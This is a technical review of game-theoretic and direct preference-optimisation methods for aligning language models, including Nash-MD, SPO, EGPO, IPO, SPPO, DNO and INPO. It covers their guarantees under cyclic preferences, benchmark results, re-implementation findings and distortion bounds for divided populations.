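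They also argue that the Nash policy represents a divided population better. In a simplified version of their example, 30% of people prefer B to A, 35% prefer A to C, and 35% prefer C to B, with each group indifferent about the other pairs. The Nash policy answers A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%. A reward model scores A slightly higher than the rest, so reinforcement learning without a KL penalty would produce a policy that always answers A. If the first group grew to just over a third, the policy would always answer B.

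Restoring RLHF's KL penalty weakens the contrast. From equal starting probabilities, RLHF at $\beta = 0.1$ gives A 45%, C 32% and B 23%, although lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 raises A's share to 96%. The Nash policy can also change abruptly. It varies smoothly while the preferences form a cycle, but with only two answers it jumps from one to the other when the vote crosses 50%.

#### The Nash-MD update

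To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, named after the optimisation method mirror descent. Each update begins by mixing the current policy $\pi_t$ with the reference policy:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. It then raises the probability of answers that do well against this mixture:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big).$$

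The mixing pulls the policy back towards the reference policy at every step, and it needs only two models in memory. With a suitable schedule of step sizes, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after $T$ updates is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$.

This guarantee applies to a policy with a separate probability for each answer. For a language model, Munos and colleagues sample one answer from the current policy and one from an approximate mixture, computed token by token. The preference model compares the two, and its probability serves as the reward for a single gradient step. Even if the bound applied to their experiment, it would constrain the policy little, since it allows a KL divergence of 12.5 with $\beta = 0.008$ and 10,000 steps.

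#### Summarising Reddit posts

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using 92,820 human comparisons. Their preference model agreed with people on 78% of test pairs, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. They then used a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, to judge the trained policies against each other. The table shows how the results changed with the reference policy's weight in the mixture. With a weight of 0, the policy plays against itself, and with a weight of 1, it plays against the fixed reference policy.

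| Reference policy's weight in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 | 14.8% |

Training against a fixed opponent worked badly, as one would expect if the policy learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. The best mixture beat RLHF by a clear margin, but it was the best of several settings. The dip at 0.25 also suggests that results vary from run to run by more than the sampling error of about 2 points. Munos and colleagues say they don't mean to show that either approach is better, since the two rely on different learned models. They didn't measure whether the preferences contained cycles, so the gain may be unrelated to cycles.

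### Self-play with one policy

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a simpler method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO). For each prompt, the current policy writes $k$ answers. A preference model or a person compares every pair, and each answer's reward is its average win rate against the others:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j).$$

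An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO then updates the policy. Suppose that, in the two-thirds cycle, the policy writes A four times and C once. C beats A two thirds of the time, so C's reward is 0.67, while each A gets 0.46. Training makes C more common, which raises the reward for B. Unlike a reward model's scores, these rewards change as the policy changes.

The game has two players, but SPO trains only one policy. One is enough because both players can start with the same policy and use the same learning rule. Each player's reward for an answer is that answer's win rate against the other player's policy. Since the policies are the same, so are the rewards, and both players make the same update. Their policies therefore stay identical, and SPO doesn't need to store a second one.

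Self-play approaches the Nash policy if the learning rule has "no regret", meaning that over many steps, no single fixed answer would have won noticeably more often than the policies did. A policy playing against itself always wins half the time on average, so no fixed answer could have won much more than half the time against the sequence of policies. Playing against that sequence is the same as playing against its average, so no answer beats the average policy by much either.

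#### Tests on simulated robots

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, and left language models to future work. They used programmed preferences instead of human ones. As a baseline, they trained a reward model that they kept updating with new comparisons, which should work better than the fixed reward model of standard RLHF.

In one test, three groups each had consistent preferences over three options, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. The researchers varied the groups' sizes and calculated the exact Nash policy each time. Averaged over 50 million steps, SPO's choices matched that policy almost exactly, while reward-model training typically settled on a single option. Updating the reward model less often made the policy settle early on an arbitrary option, and updating it more often made training unstable.

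In another test, a simulated four-legged robot moved around a plane and had to get at least a certain distance from the centre. Each final position lost to positions about 45 degrees further round, so no direction was best. Over training, the robot's final position moved round in full circles. It covered all directions evenly on average, as the Nash policy should, but at any point in training it favoured a particular direction.

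When one true reward explained every preference, SPO also learned at least as quickly as training with a reward model. When preferences were randomly flipped, it did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learned reward model averages out the errors, whereas their version of SPO used the noisy comparisons directly. A method that handles cyclic preferences well can therefore still be the worse choice when labels are noisy.

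### When the latest policy keeps rotating

The circling robot illustrates a general problem with self-play. Consider the plain update

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

in the two-thirds cycle, starting with 80% for A and 10% each for B and C. C wins 62% of its comparisons against this policy, so C grows. Once C is common, B does best, and after B it is A's turn again. With very small steps, the product of the three probabilities stays constant, so the policy passes through 80% C and 80% B and returns to 80% A. With larger steps it spirals outwards. The average over time still approaches one third for each answer.

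Using the average policy would mean keeping every past model and picking one at random for each answer, which is impractical for large language models. Averaging the models' parameters is more practical but isn't equivalent. When Munos and colleagues tried this, the averaged models won 47.7% and 51.0% of comparisons with RLHF. SPO's practical version keeps whichever past policy did best on validation data, and the proof about averages doesn't cover that choice.

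Several methods make the latest policy itself converge. The table compares their guarantees.

| Method | What converges | Target | How the error falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Average policy | Nash policy | About $1/\sqrt{T}$ |
| Nash-MD | Latest policy | Penalised equilibrium | About $1/T$ |
| Extragradient | Latest policy | Penalised equilibrium | By a constant factor per step |
| Optimistic update | Latest policy | Nash policy | By a constant factor per step, after an initial period |

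A KL penalty stops the rotation by pulling the policy inwards, as in Nash-MD, but it also shifts the equilibrium away from the Nash policy. In the example that started at 80%, the equilibrium at $\beta = 0.1$ still gave A 63%. Lowering $\beta$ brings the equilibrium closer to the Nash policy but weakens the pull.

#### Looking one step ahead

Extragradient methods take a trial step before each real one. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, apply this idea to the penalised game:

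$$\pi_{t+1/2}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)},$$

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_{t+1/2})}.$$

Both steps start from $\pi_t$, but the real step uses win rates against the trial policy. When preferences form a cycle, the trial step shows which answer is about to become common, so the real step can favour the answer that beats it.

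Zhou and colleagues prove that the bound on the distance to the equilibrium is multiplied by $1-\eta\beta$ at every step. Approximating the original Nash policy with an error of $\varepsilon$ instead means setting $\beta$ very low, and the number of steps then grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Random errors in the win rates don't slow convergence, but they leave an error that grows as $\beta$ falls.

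The proof assumes a separate parameter for every possible answer and direct access to people's true preferences. It also requires a step size of at most $1/(\beta + 2N + 1)$, where $N$ is the number of possible answers. With three answers and $\beta = 0.1$, the bound halves about every 49 steps. With a million answers, halving it would take about 14 million steps, and a language model has far more than a million possible answers. The theorem therefore explains why the method stops rotating, but doesn't predict how fast a language model will learn.

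Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on prompts about safety, with a second Gemma-2-2B supplying the preferences. The best EGPO model beat the reference policy 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for their own implementation of Nash-MD and 55.2% for an existing one. It won 53% to 56% of comparisons against their Nash-MD. The model that supplied the preferences also judged the results, and the experiment did not include RLHF or DPO for comparison.

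They also report "non-transitive" preferences, because one method beat Nash-MD directly but did worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy. Both methods still beat the reference policy, so the results don't form a cycle and the three can be ranked.

#### Reusing the previous step

Optimistic updates avoid the extra evaluation by using the previous step's win rates to predict the next step's. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that with these updates the latest policy converges to a Nash policy without any KL penalty. In their simulation of an even cycle, a policy that began near a single answer oscillated before settling.

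The proof requires a Nash policy that gives every answer some probability. The three-answer cycle has one, but two answers with a 60–40 vote don't, and neither does any set with a Condorcet winner. A single answer that loses to all the others is enough to break the condition, and a language model can always produce one by writing nonsense. Even when the condition holds, the speed of convergence depends on the game. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that, for a broad class of methods including this one, the latest policy can converge arbitrarily slowly even in simple games with two choices. Their experiments used constructed games with 10 or 100 answers, and they lacked the resources to repeat them on a language model.

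### More comparisons and a model to trust

Training a model through a game between answers takes more computation than training it to maximise a reward score. A reward model can score a single answer, whereas SPO needs at least two answers to each prompt and compares every pair. Nash-MD makes one comparison at a time, but it has to run both the current and the reference policy to generate the opponent's answer. EGPO makes two updates in each iteration.

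In some of the robot tests, SPO made about 1 million preference queries, compared with 2.5 million for the reward model, by comparing each new attempt with a stored queue of recent ones. This method doesn't carry over to language models, because answers to different prompts can't be compared.

People can't compare answers at every training step, so a learned preference model usually replaces them. In principle, this removes one weakness of reward models, because a preference model's target for each pair is the share of people who prefer one answer, however often the pair appears in the data. In the earlier cycle with 100, 100 and 10 comparisons, perfect estimates would still give each answer one third of the probability. But ten labels give a poor estimate. About 8% of the time, most of the ten labels would favour A over C although most people prefer C. A would then look like a Condorcet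 winner and receive all the probability.

The harm from such an error depends on its size. If every estimated win rate is within 6 points of the truth, no answer can beat the resulting Nash policy more than 56% of the time. In the cycle among groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, C beats A 55% of the time. If a model estimated this at 49%, A's share of the policy would rise from 60% to 100%, but the new policy would lose to C only 55% of the time.

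Large errors on rare answers are more dangerous, since a preference model can be accurate on average and badly wrong about an answer it has hardly seen. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, study this risk in a method that samples several answers, compares every pair and solves the game without changing the language model. They measure a policy's shortfall on a scale where losing 60% of the time to the best opponent counts as 0.2. With enough samples, the shortfall is at most

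$$3\,\varepsilon\, C,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the preference model's typical error on pairs from the reference policy and $C$ is one divided by the probability of that policy's rarest answer. Hosseini and colleagues also construct cases in which no method can avoid a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon C$. If the typical error is 1 point and the rarest answer has a probability of 5%, the limit is 0.6, which allows an opponent to win 80% of the time. For a real language model, $C$ is so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

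In the summarisation experiment, the self-play policy beat RLHF 74% of the time when judged by the preference model used in training, with the KL penalty included, and 49% of the time when judged by PaLM 2. The penalty explains some of the difference, but the gap also suggests that the policy had learned to produce summaries favoured by that particular preference model.

Collecting new comparisons during training could correct such errors, but *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the theory of doing so as limited. One earlier method with a guarantee requires both an exact game solver and an explicit preference model.

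*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) builds uncertainty about preferences into the game. The opponent chooses both a rival policy and the preference probabilities, which must stay within a fixed distance of the estimates. The trained policy therefore has to do well even if the preference model is somewhat wrong. On summaries of Reddit posts, language-model judges preferred the robust policy to Nash-MD in five of six configurations.

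Developers have to choose how far the opponent may change the preferences, and too much caution is also harmful. If the opponent could choose any preferences and there were no KL penalty, the safest policy would give every possible answer the same probability, including the bad ones.

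## Direct losses that do not assume a single score

The methods in the previous section use reinforcement learning to search for the Nash policy. DPO avoids reinforcement learning, but its derivation relies on the Bradley-Terry model. A method can avoid both reinforcement learning and the Bradley-Terry model by training on preference pairs with a simple loss, as DPO does, but one that fits win rates instead of scores.

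### IPO and the fixed opponent

Azar and colleagues proposed such a loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), as a remedy for DPO's extreme behaviour on unanimous labels. Its objective is

$$\max_\pi\; P(\pi \succ \mu) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the answers in the dataset. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the average log-odds of winning, so raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% counts for nearly six times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. IPO uses the win rate itself (hence "identity"), so the first change counts for less than a tenth of the second.

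The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \mu)/\beta}$. Estimating $P(y \succ \mu)$ for every answer would take many comparisons, but Azar and colleagues show that single labels are enough. In terms of the implicit reward $s_\theta$, and up to a constant factor, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) - \tfrac12\Big)^2.$$

The squared loss gives each label a target gap of one half in favour of the chosen answer, and averages the targets when labels conflict. A 3-to-2 vote therefore gives a gap of 0.1 and a unanimous vote gives 0.5, compared with 0.41 and infinity under DPO. If a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, every gap shrinks to $1-2\varepsilon$ times its original size and the order of the answers stays the same.

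With more than two answers, the best fit sets each implicit reward to the answer's win rate against $\mu$, plus a constant. This win rate is a Borda score that weights each opponent by its probability under $\mu$. In the earlier example about colours, red wins 63% of the time against an even mixture of the three, blue 57% and green 30%, counting a colour against itself as half a win. From equal starting probabilities, IPO at $\beta = 0.1$ therefore gives red a probability of 65% and blue 33%. DPO also favours red, but more strongly, with a probability of about 95%.

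IPO and DPO rank all the answers identically when one model writes both answers in each pair, the data are unlimited and the policy can represent any distribution, because DPO's fitted Bradley-Terry scores order the answers by the same win rates that IPO uses. Azar and colleagues give an example with four answers where the two trained policies differ in their most likely answer. With IPO, it is an answer that beats each of the others 75% of the time. With DPO, it is one that beats a single rival 99% of the time. If every pair were compared equally often, an exact DPO fit would also make the first of these the most likely, so the difference probably comes from how they sampled the pairs or ran the training.

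A fixed opponent also has weaknesses that the policy can exploit. In the earlier cycle, where the model writes B ten times as often as A or C, A wins 62.5% of its comparisons against that model. At $\beta = 0.01$, IPO gives A more than 99.9% of the probability, even though C beats A two thirds of the time.

*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, by Wei, Guo and colleagues, extends IPO to two kinds of preference label. Their method maximises the win rate on one, such as helpfulness, while limiting how often the policy's answers lose on the other, such as harm. This avoids mixing the two criteria in one label, which can cause preference cycles.

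### Fresh samples can change the winner

Online IPO, from Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, keeps the loss but replaces the fixed dataset. The current policy writes two answers, a learned preference model compares them, and the policy takes a training step. The opponent therefore changes along with the policy. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the policy can come to rest only where

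$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\beta},$$

which is the equilibrium of the penalised game in the previous section. They also prove that the average update is the same as in self-play. In the example about colours, online IPO at $\beta = 0.1$ comes to rest with blue at 64% and red at 31%, so the majority's favourite now comes first. In the cycle where the model mostly writes B, at $\beta = 0.01$, each answer ends up with between 28% and 38%.

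Online DPO has no such link to the penalised game. With two answers, its resting point matches the equilibrium only if people are split 50–50. But the practical difference may be small. The gradient that Calandriello and colleagues derive implies that online DPO rests where

$$P(y \succ \pi) = \sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,\sigma\big(s(y) - s(y')\big)$$

for every answer $y$. As $\beta$ shrinks, ever smaller gaps in implicit reward are enough to produce the policy's odds, so for answers the policy still gives, the right side approaches one half. No answer then beats the policy more than half the time, so it is close to a Nash policy. In the colour example at $\beta = 0.1$, online DPO answers "blue" about 97% of the time. Fresh samples alone are enough to change the winner from red to blue, even with DPO's loss. Neither method is guaranteed to reach its resting point, and in a cycle the policy may keep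 rotating.

Calandriello and colleagues compared the methods on summarisation by training a 770-million-parameter policy three times with each and having PaLM 2 judge the summaries. Online IPO won 61% of comparisons with online DPO, which used the same preference model and also learned from fresh samples. Online IPO won 62% against Nash-MD and 79% against RLHF. The comparison with RLHF is less fair because the researchers chose every other method's settings and stopping point by its win rate against a fixed RLHF model.

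Online IPO's win over online DPO shows that the loss can matter when everything else is similar, but it doesn't show that the game's equilibrium is the reason. Nash-MD targets nearly the same equilibrium as online IPO, yet it did no better than online DPO, winning 48% of comparisons against it. Online IPO updates the probabilities of both answers in each pair, while Nash-MD updates only one, which may make online IPO's training less noisy.

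### SPPO, DNO and INPO

Three other methods work in rounds. In each round, they sample a large batch of answers, obtain comparisons and train on them before sampling again. All three start from the self-play update of the previous section, $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t) - \log Z_t,$$

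where $Z_t$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. As in DPO's derivation, $Z_t$ is too large a sum to compute.

#### SPPO

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, replace $\log Z_t$ with $\eta/2$. This is accurate for small steps, because a policy's average win rate against itself is one half. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets out the steps. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a judge compares every pair of them, and each answer's average win rate $\hat P$ goes into the loss

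$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\big)\Big)^2.$$

SPPO gives each answer its own target. An answer that wins more than half its comparisons should become more probable, while DPO's loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable. Wu and colleagues prove that exact updates lead to an approximate Nash policy.

The judge in their experiments was PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. *S-SPPO* (2026) criticises the loss for ignoring how similar two answers are, and adjusts the targets to account for this. This could help with label noise, since a choice between two nearly identical answers is often close to random.

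#### DNO

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, compare two answers at a time, so $Z_t$ cancels. Direct Nash optimisation (DNO) uses a cross-entropy loss like DPO's but with a soft target,

$$\sigma\big(P(y_1 \succ \pi_t) - P(y_2 \succ \pi_t)\big).$$

If two answers win 70% and 40% of their comparisons with the current policy, the target probability for preferring the first is 57%, whereas a DPO label would be 100%. Rosset and colleagues bound the error of each update when data are limited, and the average of all the policies approaches a Nash policy.

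They also prove that each exact update produces a policy that beats the previous one at least half the time. They call this monotonic improvement, but the guarantee is weak when preferences form a cycle, because each new policy can beat the one before it and the sequence can still return to where it began.

#### INPO

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, needs only one label per pair. The current policy writes both answers, a preference model picks one, and the loss is

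$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log\frac{\tilde\pi_t(y_w)}{\tilde\pi_t(y_l)} - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2,$$

where $\tilde\pi_t$ is the mixture of current and reference policies from Nash-MD. As in IPO, the average of many single labels gives the difference in win rates. The KL penalty towards the reference policy allows a stronger guarantee than for SPPO or DNO. With exact updates, the latest policy approaches the penalised equilibrium, and its KL divergence from that equilibrium falls at a rate of about $1/T$ after $T$ rounds. The average policy's shortfall against the best opponents falls at about $1/\sqrt{T}$, which *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) improves to $1/T$ by using optimistic updates.

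The table compares these methods with DPO repeated on fresh samples, which fits each label as a certain win.

| Method | Who compares | Difference from repeated DPO | Proved for exact training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | Learned preference model | Finite target for each label | Rests only at the penalised equilibrium |
| SPPO | PairRM | Fits each answer's own win rate | Reaches an approximate Nash policy |
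| DNO in theory | Any preference function | Fits the difference between win rates | Average policy approaches a Nash policy |
| DNO in practice | GPT-4-Turbo, by rating answers | Same loss, different choice of pairs | Nothing |
| INPO | Pairwise preference model | Finite target; also stays near the reference policy | Latest policy approaches the penalised equilibrium |

The practical version of DNO uses DPO's loss, and Rosset and colleagues describe it as a carefully designed iterative DPO. They have GPT-4-Turbo rate six answers, five from the policy and one from GPT-4-Turbo itself, and train only on pairs whose ratings clearly differ.

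### Benchmark results

The papers report length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4-Turbo is both the opponent and the judge.

| Method | Starting model | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 28.5% |
| SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.8% |
| DNO, UltraFeedback prompts | Orca-2.5 (7B) | 22.6% |
| DNO, about ten times as many prompts | Orca-2.5 (7B) | 33.1% |
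| INPO | Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning | 42.6% |

These are large gains. Orca-2.5 started at 10.8%, and SPPO added more than 11 points to each of its starting models. But the rows differ in starting model, judge and amount of data, so we can't use them to rank the methods. A method also doesn't have to be formulated as a game to score highly. SimPO, a variant of DPO that still gives each answer a single score and trains on a fixed dataset, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 44.7%.

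### Answers the policy never writes

A policy trained on its own samples can't learn that an answer is good if it almost never generates that answer. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* constructs a case in which the number of comparisons INPO needs grows exponentially with $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, the policy remains far from equilibrium with at least 90% probability even after 1.8 billion comparisons. At $\beta = 0.1$, the lower bound is vacuous.

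This matters for cycles because the answer that beats the current favourite may be rare. Suppose A beats B and C beats A, but the policy almost never generates C. A then looks like a Condorcet winner. The paper proposes training a second policy to find opponents in poorly covered parts of the game, and comparing its answers with those of earlier policies. Under the paper's assumptions, this removes the exponential factor. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a simplified version did better than the other methods.

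### DNO re-implemented

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently re-implemented practical DNO in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 on about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, using a different third in each of three rounds.

For each prompt, the model wrote five answers and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o then rated all six from 0 to 6. An answer rated 5 or 6 could be the winner of a pair. The loser had to be rated at least two points lower, or one point lower if the model's answer beat GPT-4o's. DPO then trained the model on these pairs with $\beta = 0.1$. Each round also replayed some pairs from earlier rounds, which the paper calls look-back.

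The next table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 prompts. GPT-4o is both the opponent and the judge here, so the figures aren't comparable with those above.

| | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| DPO on fixed data | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 13.6% |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 18.4% |

After three rounds, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored higher than the untrained 70-billion-parameter version (41.4%). The average answer also grew longer with training, from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral.

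When larger open models rated the answers instead of GPT-4o, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral 82%. But GPT-4o still judged the final results, and Tsai and colleagues didn't record which model supplied the teacher's answers in those runs.

They also removed parts of the method, using a separate set of Llama runs.

| Version | Length-corrected | Uncorrected | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
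| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No GPT-4o answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's answer always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's answer won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No look-back | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Each change lowered the length-corrected win rate by 6 to 9 points. The run without look-back started from a different model and scored 9.9 points lower than a matching run. The uncorrected win rates barely changed, though, and the full method produced the longest answers. Its advantage therefore depends heavily on the length correction, which Tsai and colleagues hadn't validated for such long answers.

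Other weaknesses make small differences hard to interpret. In 2024, Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Switching between two learning rates changed the win rate against an older GPT-4 by 5 to 10 points, about as much as removing a component did. GPT-4o was also the teacher, annotator, opponent and judge. Language models tend to favour text that resembles their own, so some of the gain may come from imitating GPT-4o's style.

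### Where practical DNO leaves its theory

The guarantees for DNO don't carry over to the version that people run, which differs from the theoretical algorithm in several ways:

- **Ratings replace win rates.** GPT-4o gives each answer a number, and the training pairs follow those numbers. Since each prompt is rated only once, its pairs can't contain a cycle.
- **The targets are too extreme.** Win rates differ by at most 1, so the theoretical target is at most $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. Practical DNO uses 100%. Rosset and colleagues justify this by rescaling the rewards and keeping only pairs with a large margin, but a two-point difference in rating needn't mean a large difference in win rate.
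- **Some answers don't come from the current policy.** The teacher's answers affect which pairs qualify, and look-back replays comparisons between older policies' answers. Even the new samples become outdated as training proceeds within a round.
- **The result is a single policy.** The proof concerns the average of many policies, whereas Tsai and colleagues ran three rounds and evaluated individual checkpoints.

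### What causes the gains?

None of these benchmark experiments measured whether the methods handle cycles better, and Tsai and colleagues say they didn't test it. Better handling of cycles can't explain practical DNO's results, because its training pairs contain no cycles within a prompt. Self-play may also be unnecessary. When the policy wrote only one answer per prompt, every training pair compared that answer with GPT-4o's, and the model still reached 44.9%, slightly more than with five answers.

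The teacher's answers seem to matter more. Without them, Llama's gain fell from 12.2 to 5.3 points, although a judge other than GPT-4o might have found a smaller difference.

Fresh samples also seem to help. Rosset and colleagues collected all the pairs from three rounds of DNO, shuffled them and trained the original model on them in one go. The length-corrected win rate was 18.6%, compared with 22.6% when they trained in rounds, so about two thirds of the gain remained. The shuffled run scored higher on MT-Bench, at 7.70 against 7.48, so the benefit of training in rounds depends on the benchmark.

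Cycles could still explain the results of SPPO and INPO, since their judges compare answers in pairs. Wu and colleagues report that SPPO did better than iterative DPO and IPO, which supports its choice of loss. But SPPO also differs from DPO in fitting each answer's own probability, which could help even if one set of scores explained every preference. Tsai and colleagues ran both SPPO and online DPO, but both ended up worse than the starting model after little tuning, so those runs can't show whether cycles matter.

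A useful control would change only the judge and keep the starting model, prompts, sampling schedule, teacher and number of updates the same. One run would use a pairwise preference model. The other would use the scores that best fit that model's preferences, which removes the cycles and leaves most of the other preferences intact. Researchers could then compare the two runs separately on prompts where the pairwise model's preferences form cycles and on prompts where they don't. If an advantage appeared equally on both kinds of prompt, it would have to come from something other than cycles. To measure the effect of fresh samples, researchers could add a run that trains only on the first round's pairs for the same number of updates, which is one of the controls that Tsai and colleagues say is missing.

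The test would also need a different measure of success. AlpacaEval compares every policy with one fixed opponent, but a Nash policy is meant to win at least half the time against any opponent. In the cycle with two-thirds majorities, if the benchmark's opponent always answers A, a policy that always answers C wins two thirds of the time and the Nash policy wins half the time. Training a new opponent against each finished policy would reveal the difference, because an opponent that learned to answer B would beat the policy that always answers C two thirds of the time and the Nash policy half the time.

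## What each method guarantees to a divided population

Benchmark results have not shown that game-based methods score well because they handle cyclic preferences. The stronger case for these methods is theoretical and concerns what a method can guarantee when users want different things: whether users will be satisfied on average, whether the model will ever give more than one answer, and whether a majority's preference prevails.

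### Average satisfaction

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much satisfaction a method can lose because it sees only choices, not how much people care about them. They give each user a utility $u(y)$ between 0 and 1 for every answer. Each user then follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities:

$$P(\text{user prefers } y \text{ to } y') = \sigma\big(\gamma\,[u(y) - u(y')]\big).$$

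The sharpness $\gamma$ sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. (Gölz and colleagues write it as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to DPO's $\beta$.) At $\gamma = 4.6$, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time. Although each user's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average of those choices across users may not fit it and can contain cycles.

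The distortion of a method is the ratio

$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

for the population where that ratio is largest, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 2 means that some population gets only half the average utility it could have had.

Average utility is a debatable goal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends it with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem shows that society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both follow the standard axioms for choice under risk, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between options whenever every individual is. Adding utilities also requires that a utility of 1 mean the same for everyone, which preference comparisons can't confirm.

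### A mild majority and an intense minority

Suppose 18% of people value answer A at 1 and B at 0. The other 82% value B at 0.1 and A at 0. With $\gamma = 4.6$, the minority choose A 99% of the time, but the majority choose B only 61% of the time because their preference is weak. Overall, B wins 50.4% of comparisons.

RLHF, DPO and Nash learning all favour B, and with a weak enough KL penalty they produce B almost every time. But A's average utility is 0.18, more than twice B's 0.082.

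One comparison from each person doesn't provide enough information to do better, because a different population could produce the same result. If everyone valued B about 0.004 more than A, B would also win 50.4% of comparisons, but B would then be the right choice.

Gölz and colleagues turn this into a limit on every method. They use many answers, one of which a small minority values at 1, while the majority slightly prefers all the others. They balance the groups so that every win rate is exactly 50%. The data then give no hint about which answer is special, and a guess will rarely find it. As the majority's utility approaches zero and the number of answers grows, the loss approaches

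$$D(\gamma) = \frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}}.$$

This is 1.08 at $\gamma = 1$, about 2.3 at $\gamma = 4.6$, and close to $\gamma/2$ for larger values. Sharper choices make the problem worse, because someone who always picks the answer they value more reveals nothing about how much more they value it.

If each person makes several comparisons, an elaborate method might identify the minority from correlations between choices. The limit still applies to any method that gives no more than an equal share of the probability to an answer that loses to all the others. Both RLHF without a KL constraint and Nash learning meet this condition.

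### Why Nash learning reaches the limit

The proof for Nash learning is short. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is $\gamma/4$, and it flattens out, so a full point of utility raises the probability of winning by only $c = \sigma(\gamma) - \tfrac12$. For a user who values two answers at $u$ and $v$, it follows that

$$\sigma\big(\gamma(u-v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\gamma}{4}\,u - c\,v.$$

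Let the first answer come from the Nash policy and the second from the policy with the highest average utility, and average over users. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every policy, so the left side is at least zero. The right side becomes $\gamma/4$ times the Nash policy's average utility minus $c$ times the best policy's. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most $\gamma/(4c) = D(\gamma)$ times the Nash policy's.

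The argument still holds under a KL limit, because if both players must stay within the same distance of the reference policy, the best policy within that distance is still a possible opponent. The bound holds for any reference policy, any KL limit and any choice of pairs to compare, as long as every pair appears in the data. It also holds with a KL penalty, if the result is compared with policies no further from the reference policy than it is.

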